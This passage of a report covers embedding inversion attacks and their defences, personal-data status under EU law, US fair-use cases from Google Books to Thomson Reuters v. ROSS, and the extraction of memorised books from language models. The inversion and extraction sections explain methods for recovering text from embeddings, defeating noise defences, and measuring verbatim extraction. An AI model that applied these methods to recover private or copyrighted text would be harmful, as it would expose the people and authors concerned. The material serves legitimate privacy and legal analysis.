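Other recent attacks need less preparation than Vec2Text. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) uses a correction model that works on embedding models that weren't used to train it. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no leaked examples but still has to query the embedding model.

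### Noise and rounding

An operator can add a small random number to each number in an embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured how this affects search and inversion. They scored search with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the top ten results are ranked. They scored inversion with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 here and measures how many short word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original.

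| Noise level | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in an embedding lowers search quality by only 2% and makes the reconstructed text mostly wrong. At 0.1, search no longer works. The noise moves an embedding of length one with 768 numbers by about 0.28 at the lower level and about 2.8 at the higher one. The higher figure exceeds 2, the greatest possible distance between two such embeddings.

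The attacker in that test, where noise looked like an easy defence, had trained only on embeddings without noise. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who expects noise. Training Vec2Text on noisy embeddings helped this attacker only a little. If the embedding service adds noise to every output, the embedding of the attacker's guess is noisy too, so the difference between the guess's embedding and the stored one contains both sets of noise.

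Wang and colleagues therefore trained another network to remove the noise from both embeddings before comparing them. The attacker has no clean embeddings to learn from, but a statistical formula can estimate the network's error from noisy ones alone if the size of the noise is known. The attacker can estimate that size to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times and measuring how much the output varies. At a noise level of 0.01, removing the noise raised BLEU on 32-token texts from 19 to 49, compared with 63 for embeddings without noise. At 0.02, it was 40. They didn't report exact recovery or search quality, so their results don't show how much noise would prevent recovery or how much that noise would harm search. A noise level of 0.1 ruins search, so an operator would have to stay below that.

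Rounding each number in an embedding to 8 bits has almost no effect on search. On one of the five collections that Seputis and colleagues tested, search quality stayed at 0.281 while BLEU fell from 59 to 19. On another, with much shorter texts, BLEU fell only from 36 to 27. Their inversion model had not been trained on rounded embeddings, so this test has the same weakness as the early tests of noise. A rounded embedding with 1,536 numbers is still 1,536 bytes, about twelve times the size of 32 tokens of text.

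*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies all embeddings by a secret factor. If the factor is a single number and the embeddings originally had length one, an attacker can undo this by dividing each embedding by its new length.

### Personal data and copies

Under EU law, whether embeddings count as personal data depends partly on who holds them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection regulators, treat data as anonymous if it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. By that test, embeddings of short hospital notes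 would probably be personal data for a hosting company that can use the same embedding model.

The board has already considered a similar argument about generative models. Hamburg's data protection authority said in a discussion paper that language models store texts only as numerical tokens and embeddings, not in their original form (Hamburg DPA, 2024). LexBlog reports that the board rejected this position in December 2024 and said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if nobody can extract that data. The opinion is about models, but if regulators applied the same reasoning to search indexes, converting a text to numbers wouldn't be enough to make it anonymous.

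Copyright protects wording, not facts, so an inversion that recovers a patient's name but garbles the sentence is a privacy problem and probably not a copyright one. U.S. copyright law defines a copy as an object from which a work can be perceived or reproduced "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device", and an inversion model could be such a device. A defendant could reply that the inversion model supplies much of the wording, and that an embedding whose text nobody can recover doesn't contain the work in any useful sense. The U.S. Copyright Office considers model parameters to be copies only where they retain a substantial amount of protected expression. If the same test applied to embeddings, the answer would depend on how much protected expression they preserve.

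The amount of text an attacker could recover would depend heavily on the size of the chunks. The invented archive's sentence about the closure of Alder Bridge is 96 characters long, well within the range where inversion works best. An operator who embedded each sentence of the minutes separately might therefore be keeping most of their wording in recoverable form. With one embedding for every 500 tokens, current attacks would probably recover the subject and some names, but little of the wording. In both cases, the search product might never display any of the text, so users would have no sign that anyone could reconstruct it.

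Most search systems also store the text itself, because they need it to show excerpts or to give passages to a model that writes answers. The operator then clearly has a copy, so inversion matters mainly if the embeddings leak or go to another company without the text. It also matters if the archive deletes the council minutes but leaves their embeddings in the index, because someone may still be able to recover part of the text.

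## Google Books and the legality of searching full copies

*Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015) is the leading American decision on whether a search operator may copy whole works without the owners' permission. Google had copied more than 20 million books and let the public search them and read a few lines at a time. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that this was fair use.

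### The four factors

Section 107 of the U.S. Copyright Act allows fair use for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. A court has to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part is
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

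Judges weigh the factors together, case by case, and whoever did the copying has to prove it was fair. The Supreme Court has called the market effect the most important factor, while the nature of the work rarely decides a case.

Arguments about purpose usually concern whether a use is "transformative". According to the Association of Research Libraries, Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the Google opinion, coined the phrase "transformative use" in a 1990 article. The Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1994, in a case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". A transformative use adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, so it is less likely to replace the original. The parody had a good claim because a parody has to copy some of its target to make its point.

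Leval wrote that the clearest transformative purposes are to comment on the original work or to provide information about it. Changing a work's form isn't enough to make a use transformative. A film of a novel changes the novel a great deal, but the copyright owner holds the right to make such adaptations, known as derivative works.

### What Google copied and what it showed

In 2004 Google began making agreements with large research libraries, including those of Harvard, Oxford and the University of Michigan. The libraries chose the books, and Google scanned them, extracted the text and indexed it. Most of the books were non-fiction and out of print, but many were still under copyright, and Google didn't ask the authors for permission. Three of them, including Jim Bouton, who wrote the baseball memoir *Ball Four*, took a copyright case against Google to the appeals court.

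Anyone could search the collection free of charge and without seeing advertisements. A search returned a list of all the books that contained the term and the number of times it appeared in each. Google also displayed short excerpts, called snippets, under strict rules:

- Google divided each page into eight horizontal strips, and each strip was one snippet. On a page of 24 lines, a snippet was three lines long.
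- A search for a term showed at most three snippets from a book, and no more than one from any page.
- Repeating the search, even from another computer, brought up the same snippets.
- Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, which the court put at about 22% of the text.
- Dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems had no snippets, because a single one might be all that a reader needed.
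- Rights holders could remove a book from snippet view by filling in an online form.

A user could still see more of a book by searching for other terms. To find out how much more, the plaintiffs' lawyers had researchers search their clients' books over a period of weeks. The researchers never reached 16% of a book's text, and most of the snippets they collected came from scattered places.

### Why the court accepted complete copies

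Google had copied the books to tell people which ones contained a given term. The court considered this highly transformative and found that Google had to copy each book in full, because an index of only part of a book can't reliably show that a term is absent. Snippets served the same purpose. In the court's example, a searcher learns that a book mentions Einstein 39 times, then sees from a snippet that Einstein is the author's cat and skips the book.

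Copying an entire work normally counts against the copier, but the court said such a case depends on how much of the work the public can then read. It thought even the 16% figure overstated this, because strips scattered through a book convey little of its sense. Leval wrote that showing every word of a book in alphabetical order would hardly replace it either. A continuous block of 16% would have raised "a very different question".

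The court accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. A student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can read the year, 1921, in a snippet from a biography without needing the book. But the year is a historical fact, which copyright doesn't protect. Similarly, a reader of the invented town archive who wants to know why Alder Bridge closed can read "cracks in the north pier" in an excerpt. That reader has also taken a fact from the minutes. The court thought snippets would rarely satisfy someone who wanted the author's writing itself.

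All three plaintiffs' books were factual, but the court gave this no weight and said it would have reached the same result for novels.

### The authors' objections

The Authors Guild (2014), a writers' organisation that joined the suit, complained in its reply brief that Google wanted to copy millions of books for profit "without having to pay authors a dime". The books project earned nothing directly, but the authors argued that it strengthened a search business with over $50 billion a year in revenue. The court replied that newspapers, book reviewers and parodists also work for profit and still rely on fair use. It saw no reason for Google's profit motive to outweigh a strong transformative purpose when the service didn't compete with the books.

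The Authors Guild also argued in its *Brief and Special Appendix for Appellants* (2014) that a snippet may contain the "heart" of a book. The argument had a precedent in a 1985 Supreme Court decision, which held that copying about 300 words was not fair use because those words were the heart of the book. Google's design largely answered this objection. It divided pages into snippets by counting lines, without regard to sentences or content, so a searcher could seldom get more than one snippet of a continuous discussion.

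The authors claimed they had lost licensing income and pointed to existing markets for digital books. Publishers already let Amazon display parts of their books, and Google had agreed to pay for broader use of its scans in a settlement that a trial judge rejected in 2011. The court found that these arrangements let people read substantial portions of a book, which Google's search did not. Authors have no exclusive right to supply information about their books, so Google had not taken a market that belonged to them.

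The court took the risk of hacking more seriously. If someone stole the scans and published them, the books could lose their value. The court said that an operator who unreasonably exposed authors to that danger might lose its fair use defence. But Google kept the scans on computers isolated from the public internet, the plaintiffs' own security expert praised its systems, and nobody had identified a theft. The libraries had downloaded at least 2.7 million copies of their own books under contracts that required them to obey copyright law and prevent the copies from spreading. The court thought the risk that the libraries would misuse or lose these copies was speculative.

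The Authors Guild then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the appeals court had let transformative use override the other fair use factors in the statute. The Supreme Court declined. The objection has some force, since Google's purpose also determined how much it could copy. But the appeals court examined the market separately and said that even a transformative use could fail to qualify as fair use if it gave the public enough text to compete with the book.

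### Page numbers, snippets and ten-minute clips

The Second Circuit had decided an easier case a year earlier, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust* (2014). HathiTrust is a library that universities created to hold digital copies of their books, many of them scanned by Google. Its public search showed which pages contained a term and how many times it appeared on each, but no text unless the copyright holder allowed it. According to a U.S. Copyright Office summary, the court called the creation of a full-text search database "quintessentially transformative". In a passage that Techdirt quotes, the judges saw "little or no resemblance" between the search results and the original text.

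The limit on display was decisive in the Second Circuit's *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018). TVEyes continuously recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and made the words searchable, mainly by copying the captions. For about $500 a month, a business could search for a term and watch clips that mentioned it. Each clip started 14 seconds before the term and ran for up to ten minutes, and clients could watch as many clips as they liked.

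| Service | What it copied | What a search gave the user | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HathiTrust | More than ten million works | Page numbers and word counts | Fair |
| Google Books | More than 20 million books | Up to three snippets per book for each term | Fair |
| TVEyes | Broadcasts from more than 1,400 channels | Clips of up to ten minutes | Clips not fair, search not challenged |

The court found the clips "somewhat transformative" because they let clients pick out relevant minutes from weeks of television. But news items are short, so ten minutes usually included everything Fox had broadcast on a subject. Clients also watched to learn the news, like other Fox viewers. TVEyes argued that its clients were doing research, but the court cited an older case in which a company's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their projects. Calling the copying transformative merely because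 it was for research would have stretched the word too far.

The argument about licensing income, which had failed against Google, succeeded against TVEyes. TVEyes's sales showed that businesses would pay for searchable clips, so Fox could have sold them itself or charged TVEyes for the right to do so. The court acknowledged that this reasoning can seem circular, because owners can demand payment only for uses that would otherwise infringe. It avoids circularity only if there is separate evidence that the use competes with the original, and in this case the evidence was that the clips were the broadcasts themselves.

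Judge Lewis Kaplan agreed with the result but doubted that the clips were transformative. He compared the search function to finding the right fish in the sea, and the clips to laying out that fish unchanged on a fishmonger's stall. Fox didn't challenge the search function on appeal, so the court didn't rule on it, but it ordered that TVEyes remain free to offer search without the clips.

### The Warhol decision and later cases

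The Supreme Court tightened the test for transformative purpose in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had based a series of pictures of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. After Prince died, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the pictures to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that this did not make the purpose of the licence favour fair use, because both works served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince and the foundation's use was commercial. When two works share a purpose and the copying is commercial, the copier now usually needs some other justification.

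*U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use* (2023), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, argued that the ruling upset nearly thirty years of settled law and would probably cause a decade or more of new disputes. Book search looks fairly safe from those disputes because Google won on the basis that its purpose differed from the authors', and its case never depended on giving their words a new meaning. The Supreme Court quoted Leval's opinion approvingly to explain why a distinct purpose can justify copying. It added that copying may also be justified when reasonably necessary for the new purpose, which closely matches Leval's reason for allowing Google to scan whole books. The decision is worse for services like TVEyes, which deliver the original work for its original purpose and add only convenience.

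Courts still rely on the search cases. Syfert's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust, 755 F.3d 87 (2d Cir. 2014)* lists later decisions that cite the case, including a 2026 ruling by the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court. The Tenth Circuit cited HathiTrust for the point that full-text search did not replace the books. The Third Circuit also favoured an online research platform that had copied building codes, as Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports. That case is a weaker guide to ordinary books because governments adopt building codes as law. Training a search tool on protected text raises a separate question. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) ruled against the developer.

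### Would the ruling cover semantic search?

The Google decision binds only the federal courts in three states, though other courts can follow it. The court limited its approval of snippets to the service "as presently structured", so another operator can't assume that it has the same protection just because it also runs a search engine. Fair use is also an American doctrine, and the European dispute over chatbots that retrieve news, *Like Company v Google*, arises under different rules.

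The operator of a semantic search tool that returns only titles and links has a strong argument that copying the documents is legal. The courts that decided these cases did not consider embeddings, but copying documents to compute embeddings is much like what Google did to build a word index. Both let users find out which documents are relevant without seeing the full copies.

Showing excerpts is riskier for a semantic search engine than it was for Google. The engine may well pick out the passage that a reader would otherwise have paid for, which strengthens the authors' argument about the heart of a book. Its excerpts can also be much longer. At ten words a line, a three-line Google snippet has about 30 words, while a 500-token chunk has well over 300, more than a full page in the court's example. Someone who keeps rephrasing a question may be able to collect neighbouring chunks and join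 them into a continuous section.

An operator could reduce these risks by copying parts of Google's design. The system could search long chunks but display only a line or two of each, permanently withhold part of every document, and limit how much of a document one person can see across all their searches. For a recipe or a short news item, even two lines may be too much, and a link alone would be safer.

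An operator may also find it hard to match Google's evidence on security, especially if it sends sentence embeddings to an outside company, because attackers can often turn embeddings back into text. Where the copies came from could matter too. Google scanned books that libraries already owned, and the court mentioned that ownership when it allowed the libraries to keep digital copies. An operator who downloaded pirated books would be in a weaker position.

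Even if the index is lawful for search, other uses of it may not be. The Supreme Court stressed in the Warhol case that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. An operator who gives the stored passages to a model that writes answers would have to justify that use separately.

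## Thomson Reuters v. ROSS and the training of a search tool

ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company, used copyrighted text to train the model that chose its search results, whereas Google put its scanned books in the search index itself. ROSS's index held only judicial opinions, which are not copyrighted in the United States, and every answer was an excerpt from one of them. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, still ruled that ROSS had infringed copyright. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first American appellate ruling on whether training AI can be fair use.

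### The search engine and its training memos

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service where lawyers look up court decisions. Above each opinion, Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of its points of law. Clicking on a headnote takes the reader to the passage it summarises. The editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and generally follow the court's language, but a headnote also has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

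Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain language instead of constructing keyword searches. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote in the Third Circuit's opinion that the search engine drew on about ten million judicial opinions and answered a question with relevant passages from them. She wrote that it was "not a generative AI" because it created no new expression.

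To train its model, ROSS needed examples of questions and the passages that answer them. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content…*, a law firm's account of the case. ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos with a subcontractor's help. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, and the writers graded every passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant.

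Suppose a court had upheld the closure of Alder Bridge in the invented town, writing that "the danger which the engineer disclosed was too pressing for the council to wait upon objectors". A Westlaw editor might summarise this as "A council may close a bridge without hearing objections if an engineer reports immediate danger." A memo writer could turn the headnote into a question by moving one word: "May a council close a bridge without hearing objections if an engineer reports immediate danger?" The graded passages might then be these:

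| Grade | How well the passage answers the question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Completely | The court's sentence about the engineer |
| Good | Mostly | A ruling that a council could close a flooded road without a hearing |
| Topical | Somewhat | A ruling on a council's duty to inspect its bridges |
| Irrelevant | Not at all | A ruling on the price of ferry tickets |

The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes because these were "an easy way" to frame questions. The passage rated "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The writers therefore took the wording of many questions from Westlaw, and often relied on a Westlaw editor's judgement about which passage answered them.

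### How the grades train a ranking model

Judge Montgomery-Reeves explains the training only in general terms, as learning patterns from inputs paired with outputs. A common way to learn from graded passages is to compare them two at a time. The model gives each passage a score s for the question, and for every pair with different grades the training program computes

loss = log(1 + exp(−(s(higher grade) − s(lower grade))))

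and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. If the great passage scores 1 and the good one scores 2, they are in the wrong order and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two scores, the loss falls to 0.31. A good passage at 2 and an irrelevant one at −1 are already far apart, with a loss of only 0.05, so that pair has little further effect on the model.

A memo with one passage of each grade provides six such comparisons, and a memo with six passages can provide up to 13. By this method, ROSS's 25,000 memos would have provided at least 150,000 comparisons.

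The contrastive training used for many embedding models only teaches them to separate matching passages from non-matching ones. Training on grades also teaches a model to rank a complete answer above a partial one. The topical passages are especially useful for this, because a model trained only on great and irrelevant passages could do well by matching subjects, ranking anything about bridges above anything about ferries. The ruling on bridge inspections is about the right subject but barely answers the question, so a model has to learn to do more than match subjects to rank it correctly.

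Once training ends, the memos are no longer needed, and the model can rank passages for questions that no memo contained. ROSS could have deleted every headnote it held without changing its search results. Deleting a generative model's training text after training would likewise leave its output unchanged.

Search results can also leave out some of the sources that deserve credit. An excerpt's source is the opinion it comes from, but the excerpt may be at the top of the list partly because a Westlaw editor once linked a similar passage to a similar point of law. In the terms Worledge and colleagues use for generated text, the editor's headnote is a contributive source of the ranking, but the search results don't show this.

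### Two rulings by the same judge

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020. ROSS closed its platform the following year and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's detailed account of the appeal. The case went to Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge temporarily sitting as a trial judge in Delaware. In September 2023 he ruled that a jury should decide originality and fair use. Two days before the trial, he postponed it and invited the parties to argue those questions again.

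On 11 February 2025 Judge Bibas reversed himself on nearly every issue and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, calls this the first American court decision on fair use and AI training data.

ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose memo questions closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. Judge Bibas compared the question, headnote, and opinion in each case. His ruling covered the 2,243 headnotes for which he concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

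This test is strict. If a question shares its wording with the headnote but not with the opinion, the writer is very unlikely to have taken it from the opinion. But the test can't detect copying from headnotes that stay close to the judge's words, because a memo writer could have found those words in the opinion too. The true number of copied headnotes is therefore probably higher, which fits with the "thousands" that the writers used.

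The Third Circuit heard the appeal before the lawsuit ended, to decide whether the headnotes were original and whether ROSS's use of them was fair. ROSS no longer disputed that the memo writers had copied headnotes, or that it was responsible for the copying.

### Whether anyone can own a headnote

Copyright protects only original expression, though the standard for originality is low. Judge Bibas, quoted in Patry's copyright blog post *Westlaw and AI* (2025), compared a judicial opinion to a block of marble and the Westlaw editor to a sculptor who decides what to cut away. On this view, even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion is original, because the editor chose which words to keep. This is a broad view of originality, since it would let a publisher claim copyright in a judge's sentence for identifying it as important.

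The Third Circuit reached the same result on narrower grounds. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work…* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the editors had to choose which issue each headnote would cover and which facts and reasoning to include, and then state the point accurately and concisely. The court found these choices creative enough for copyright protection. Brinsa reports that the court left open whether a verbatim headnote would qualify, since none of the 2,243 headnotes was verbatim.

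The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, thinks the court got this wrong. Its objection in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) concerns merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express the idea. Without that rule, the first person to write down such an idea could own the idea itself.

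Headnotes are an obvious candidate for merger. There can't be many ways to say accurately, in a sentence or two, that a council may close a dangerous bridge without a hearing, and Westlaw's editors have even fewer options because they have instructions to follow the court's language. But Judge Bibas selected the 2,243 headnotes because they differed from the opinions, so there must be at least two ways to state each of those points, though two is still few. The merger objection is probably stronger for a short headnote that states a bare rule than for a longer one whose editor had to decide which facts to include.

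### The four fair use factors

Both courts ruled for Thomson Reuters, but they disagreed about how much of Westlaw's material ROSS had taken.

| Factor | Judge Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against ROSS: it used the headnotes to develop a competing research tool | Against ROSS: the use was "minimally transformative, at best" |
| Nature of the work | For ROSS: the headnotes are not very creative | Slightly for ROSS: they are published and largely factual |
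| Amount taken | For ROSS: its users never saw a headnote | Against ROSS: it took more than it needed, and each headnote is a complete work |
| Market | Against ROSS: it meant to replace Westlaw, and could harm a potential market for training data | Against ROSS: it was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market |

ROSS's best argument was about its output, because its customers saw only public court opinions. Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas ROSS put them into training memos. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the questions ROSS put to the appeals court. In them, ROSS described its use of headnotes as internal and its product as a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs".

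The court accepted that the training step "arguably" made the use slightly different, but it considered the training's purpose. Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a service for the same purpose. There was plenty of evidence that ROSS wanted Westlaw's customers. ROSS ran advertisements comparing the two products and set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's, and its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute. Some law firms did switch.

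ROSS relied on the Google Books decision. Its position was better than Google's in one respect, because it displayed nothing from the headnotes, while Google displayed a few lines of protected books. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* points out that Judge Bibas did not address the Google case in 2025. The Third Circuit did, and according to Brinsa it answered that Google's search had a different purpose from reading a book and could even lead people to buy one, but ROSS did not intend to send anyone to Westlaw.

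ROSS also cited cases in which courts had let software companies copy a rival's code because copying was necessary to reach parts that copyright doesn't protect or to make programs work together. ROSS didn't need to copy headnotes, because LegalEase could have written the questions from the ten million free opinions ROSS had. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. A developer would find it even harder to argue necessity today, since a current language model can read an opinion and write many questions about it.

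Judge Bibas measured the amount taken by how much of the work ROSS had made available to the public, as the law firm Finnegan explains, and found that it had made none available. The Second Circuit had asked much the same about Google's snippets. The Third Circuit instead asked whether ROSS had taken more than its purpose required. Since it had found no transformative purpose and the opinions were free, any copying was too much. The developer of a search tool in the Third Circuit therefore can't count on winning this factor just by keeping copied text out of the product.

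ROSS had used only a tiny part of Westlaw, but this made no difference. Brinsa gives ROSS's figure as 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be about 22,400, ten times the 2,243 in the ruling, so the figure may count all the headnotes behind the memos or have a misplaced decimal point.

In assessing market harm, the court also considered the market for headnotes as training data. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court's finding that this market "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search feature, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes, and the court didn't think the lack of licences to other companies proved there was no market.

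The reasoning about lost licence fees is weaker than the rest. It raises the same circularity that worried the Second Circuit in the TVEyes case, but there the judges could point to businesses that paid for searchable clips. Thomson Reuters' own use shows that headnotes are valuable for training, but the company had refused to license ROSS, so it is hard to see what sale it lost. The finding that ROSS was building a replacement for Westlaw doesn't have this problem.

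After learning that it would break Westlaw's terms, ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in ROSS. One employee asked about an account while posing as a lawyer with his own practice, and another used a student account without revealing that he worked for a competitor. The court was unsure how much good faith still matters in fair use, but said that, to the extent it does, this evidence counted against ROSS.

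### Did the court count competition twice?

Sag (2025) argued in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Judge Bibas's trial court ruling confused the purpose of the use with its effect on the market. A product can compete with another and still use that product's material in a new way. If intending to compete also makes the purpose less transformative, the same fact counts against the defendant under both of the factors that usually decide a case. The Third Circuit's opinion is open to the same criticism, because it used ROSS's ambition to replace Westlaw both to distinguish the Google case and to find market harm. The Authors Alliance says the decision does "a disservice to fair use".

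ROSS was also arguably competing with Westlaw's search engine rather than with its headnotes. A lawyer who left Westlaw for ROSS could no longer read the headnotes, so ROSS wasn't offering them at a lower price. Owning the headnotes doesn't give Thomson Reuters a monopoly on legal search.

The best reply is that a headnote is a search tool. Lawyers use headnotes to find the right passage, and ROSS used them to teach a model to do the same. This is clearest with the "great" passages, where the model was often learning the same link that a Westlaw editor had made. The Supreme Court's Warhol decision also supports the result, since ROSS copied commercially for the same purpose as the original, and its only other justification for copying headnotes was that it saved effort. The court was probably right about fair use on these facts, though it could have explained more clearly why competition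 is relevant to purpose.

At the hearing in June 2026, ROSS's lawyer said that the Third Circuit's April decision for UpCodes, a platform that had copied building codes, called for an immediate reversal, according to the transcript (Third Circuit, 2026). An obvious weakness in the comparison is that people need the exact text of a building code that has become law, but they can learn the law from an opinion without reading Westlaw's summary of it. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw.

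### What it means for other search tools and for generative AI

Training a search tool can infringe copyright even if everything the tool outputs is free to copy. An archive that owns all its documents, or holds only public ones, still has to consider what its embedding model or reranker was trained on. It may not be able to find out, because many developers don't publish their training pairs. The ruling concerned the company that commissioned the training and doesn't settle whether someone who only uses the finished model is liable.

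The decision does not make all training on protected text unlawful. ROSS copied from the company it meant to replace, for a product that did the same job, when free material was available. A museum that trained a model on art reviews to search its own letters would have few of these problems. Mills overstates the decision by describing it as a rule that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. The market was one of four factors, and the court relied at least as much on ROSS's purpose.

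Lawyers disagree about what the decision means for companies that train generative models. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and Brinsa thinks it is a mistake to read the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the opposite view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other AI lawsuits.

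Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed three differences between ROSS's case and the larger ones against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. ROSS competed with Westlaw more directly than a general chatbot competes with any one novel, which helps the chatbot companies. But headnotes are much less creative than novels, so a novelist should do better than Thomson Reuters did on the fair use factor that considers the nature of the work. The third difference is that ROSS's model couldn't generate text, which could help either side. A chatbot company can argue that new writing is a more transformative result than a list of existing passages. But it can't argue, as ROSS did unsuccessfully, that its product is incapable of displaying the text it trained on.

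Mills describes one ruling on generative training, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which reached the opposite conclusion from *ROSS* on whether training was fair use. In June 2025, a trial judge in California held that training a language model on books was fair use but that storing pirated copies of them was not. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion. The Third Circuit's decisions aren't binding on that court.

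## Extracting whole books from language models

A model that generates text can output passages of its training data, which ROSS's search model could not do. Researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated almost the entire novel without access to a copy.

From most training passages, a language model learns only general patterns, such as which kinds of word tend to follow a name. But it memorises some passages, giving nearly all the probability to the original next token at every step. Given the opening of such a passage, the model can output the rest word for word. Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, but researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one passage and not another.

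### The probability of an exact copy

The usual test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50, and measures how likely it is to output the other 50 exactly. If those tokens are t₁ to t₅₀, the probability is

p = p(t₁ | opening) · p(t₂ | opening, t₁) · … · p(t₅₀ | opening, t₁, …, t₄₉)

Because the formula multiplies 50 numbers, a small change in the typical token makes a large difference to the passage.

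| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of tries for one exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 10¹⁵ |

A single unlikely token can also sharply lower the probability of generating a passage. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.98, the whole passage has a probability of 36%. If one of those tokens has a probability of 0.01 instead, the total falls to 0.4%.

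A program can find these numbers by running the model once over the real passage and reading off the probability of each token, instead of generating the text thousands of times. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so researchers mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

An older test has the model output the most probable token at each step and checks whether the result matches the original. This test misses a lot of text that can be extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an early Llama model that had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. It failed the older test because a slightly different continuation was more likely, at 14.8%. The chance of a recognisable copy was at least 36%, counting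 these two continuations and a third that was also nearly identical.

A copy doesn't have to be exact to infringe copyright, so these near-copies matter too. When Cooper and colleagues counted them, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

### Fourteen models and 200 books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of measurements on individual books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that spread through file sharing and that several developers used for training. They picked 100 at random and 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

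They repeated the 50-token test every ten characters, which meant about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the percentage of its characters in at least one extracted passage.

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. But averages conceal some extreme cases. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, yet its coverage of the first Harry Potter book was 96.3%. Much of that book remained covered even when the researchers raised the threshold:

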